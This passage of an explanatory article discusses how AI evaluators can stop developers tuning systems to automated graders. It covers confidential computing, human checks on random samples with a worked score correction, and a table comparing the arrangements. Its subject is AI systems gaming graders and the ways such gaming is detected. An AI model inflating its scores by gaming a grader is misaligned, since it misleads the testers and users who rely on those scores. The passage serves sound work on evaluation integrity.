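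However, hiding the questions and weights with confidential computing doesn't show that the grader is valid. A grader that rewards citations of irrelevant statutes would still do so inside the protected environment, and the signed report would confirm only that the right program ran. Secrecy could even make the error harder to find, because a developer that can't see the questions or answers has little basis for an appeal.

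Both sides also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever checked the program. In Google's pilot, Google was the company being tested and also ran the cloud service. The encryption should reduce how much the evaluators need to trust Google, but a flaw in the hardware or software could still expose their prompts. If developers can run the test repeatedly and see their scores, they can tune to the grader however well the computer protects it.

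### Human checks on a sample

Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, argues that automated safeguards can't solve the problem for long, because developers can build into their products anything a tester builds into a grader. If the tester combines several judges or varies the prompt, developers can train against the same combination or on many prompts. Judges from different companies have also learned from much of the same text. A judge that agrees with people when the tester first validates it may stop agreeing with them once many systems contain a similar judge.

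Dietz imagines a tester that counts the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-ranking method, as the relevant documents for each search. BM25 would then get a perfect score, however poor its results were.

Dietz concludes that testers need fresh human judgements of the current systems in every round, because a developer can't build those judgements into its product. Dietz also recommends human-made lists of the facts a good answer should contain, as long as a language model couldn't produce the same list from the question alone.

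The argument is strongest for public graders and popular commercial judges. Developers can't build a sealed grader into their products unless they obtain or copy it, and limits on scoring make copying harder. A sealed grader may therefore work as a safeguard for a year or two, even if developers could eventually build it in. New human ratings are harder to tune to than a fixed grader, but developers can still learn what raters tend to like. Reward models imitate human judgement, and a confident tone or an impressive list of citations can mislead people as well as graders.

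People don't have to rate everything. A tester can grade all the answers automatically, have people rate a random sample, and use the sample to estimate the grader's average error:

corrected score = average grader score − average of (grader score − human rating) in the sample

Suppose the grader gives a tenant chatbot an average of 7.6 over 5,000 answers. People rate 200 of those answers, and the grader's scores average 1.2 points higher than theirs, so the corrected average is 6.4. If the differences between the grader's scores and people's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error is about 2 × 2 / √200, or 0.28 points.

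The margin for the difference between two chatbots is about 0.4 points, so the tester can detect heavy gaming but can't separate nearly equal systems. Halving the margin takes four times as many ratings. The tester also needs a separate sample for each chatbot, because one company may have tuned much harder than another. Testing 20 chatbots takes 4,000 ratings. If this is too expensive, the tester could check only the leaders, where inflated scores do the most damage, but might then miss a good system that the grader had underrated. WMT has gone further and planned human ratings for almost every system in 2026.

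The sample has to be random. MLCommons plans to send cases to qualified reviewers when the evaluator has low confidence in its verdict. This should help with ambiguous answers, but a developer that has tuned successfully may produce bad answers that the evaluator passes with high confidence, and reviewers would never see them. MLCommons also plans to report how much of the prompt set qualified people have validated, which would show outsiders how much human checking supports a grade.

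Human checks depend on the quality of the ratings. For the jailbreak benchmark, nine people rated the same 40 answers and agreed well on whether each was unsafe (0.88), but less well on the two scores behind that verdict (0.54 and 0.63). A single person labelled each of the remaining 819 answers. Outsiders have to trust the tester to choose the sample fairly and find competent raters, although the tester can later publish the sampled answers and ratings so they can check them.

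### The arrangements compared

A tester can combine most of these arrangements, for example by committing to a sealed grader, running it in a protected environment and having people check a sample of its verdicts.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Whom outsiders must trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public design, private content | Questions and grader, while outsiders can judge the test's aims and methods | The tester, to follow the published design | The grader departs from its rubric on answers the validation studies left out |
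| Withheld grader, as in AILuminate | The grader, from direct tuning and use as a filter | The tester and its approved reviewers | Developers imitate it with similar open models |
| Public grader for development, sealed grader for ranking | The final ranking, while everyone can use and study the public grader | The tester, to keep the second grader sealed and apply it fairly | The two graders share errors, or scores reveal what the sealed one rewards |
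| Statistical correction, as in MINTADJUST | The ranking, from tuning to one known grader | Whoever chooses the other graders and the untuned systems | The other graders share the error, or the correction removes a real improvement |
| Rotation with commitment and later publication | The current grader from tuning, and past results from tampering | The tester, to choose the grader fairly and publish it on time | Errors come to light late, or carry over to the next grader |
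| Confidential computing | Questions and weights, from the other side | The hardware's manufacturer and whoever checked the program | An invalid grader runs securely, or repeated scores allow tuning |
| Human checks on a random sample | The link between scores and human judgement | The raters and whoever draws the sample | The sample is too small, or the answers mislead people too |
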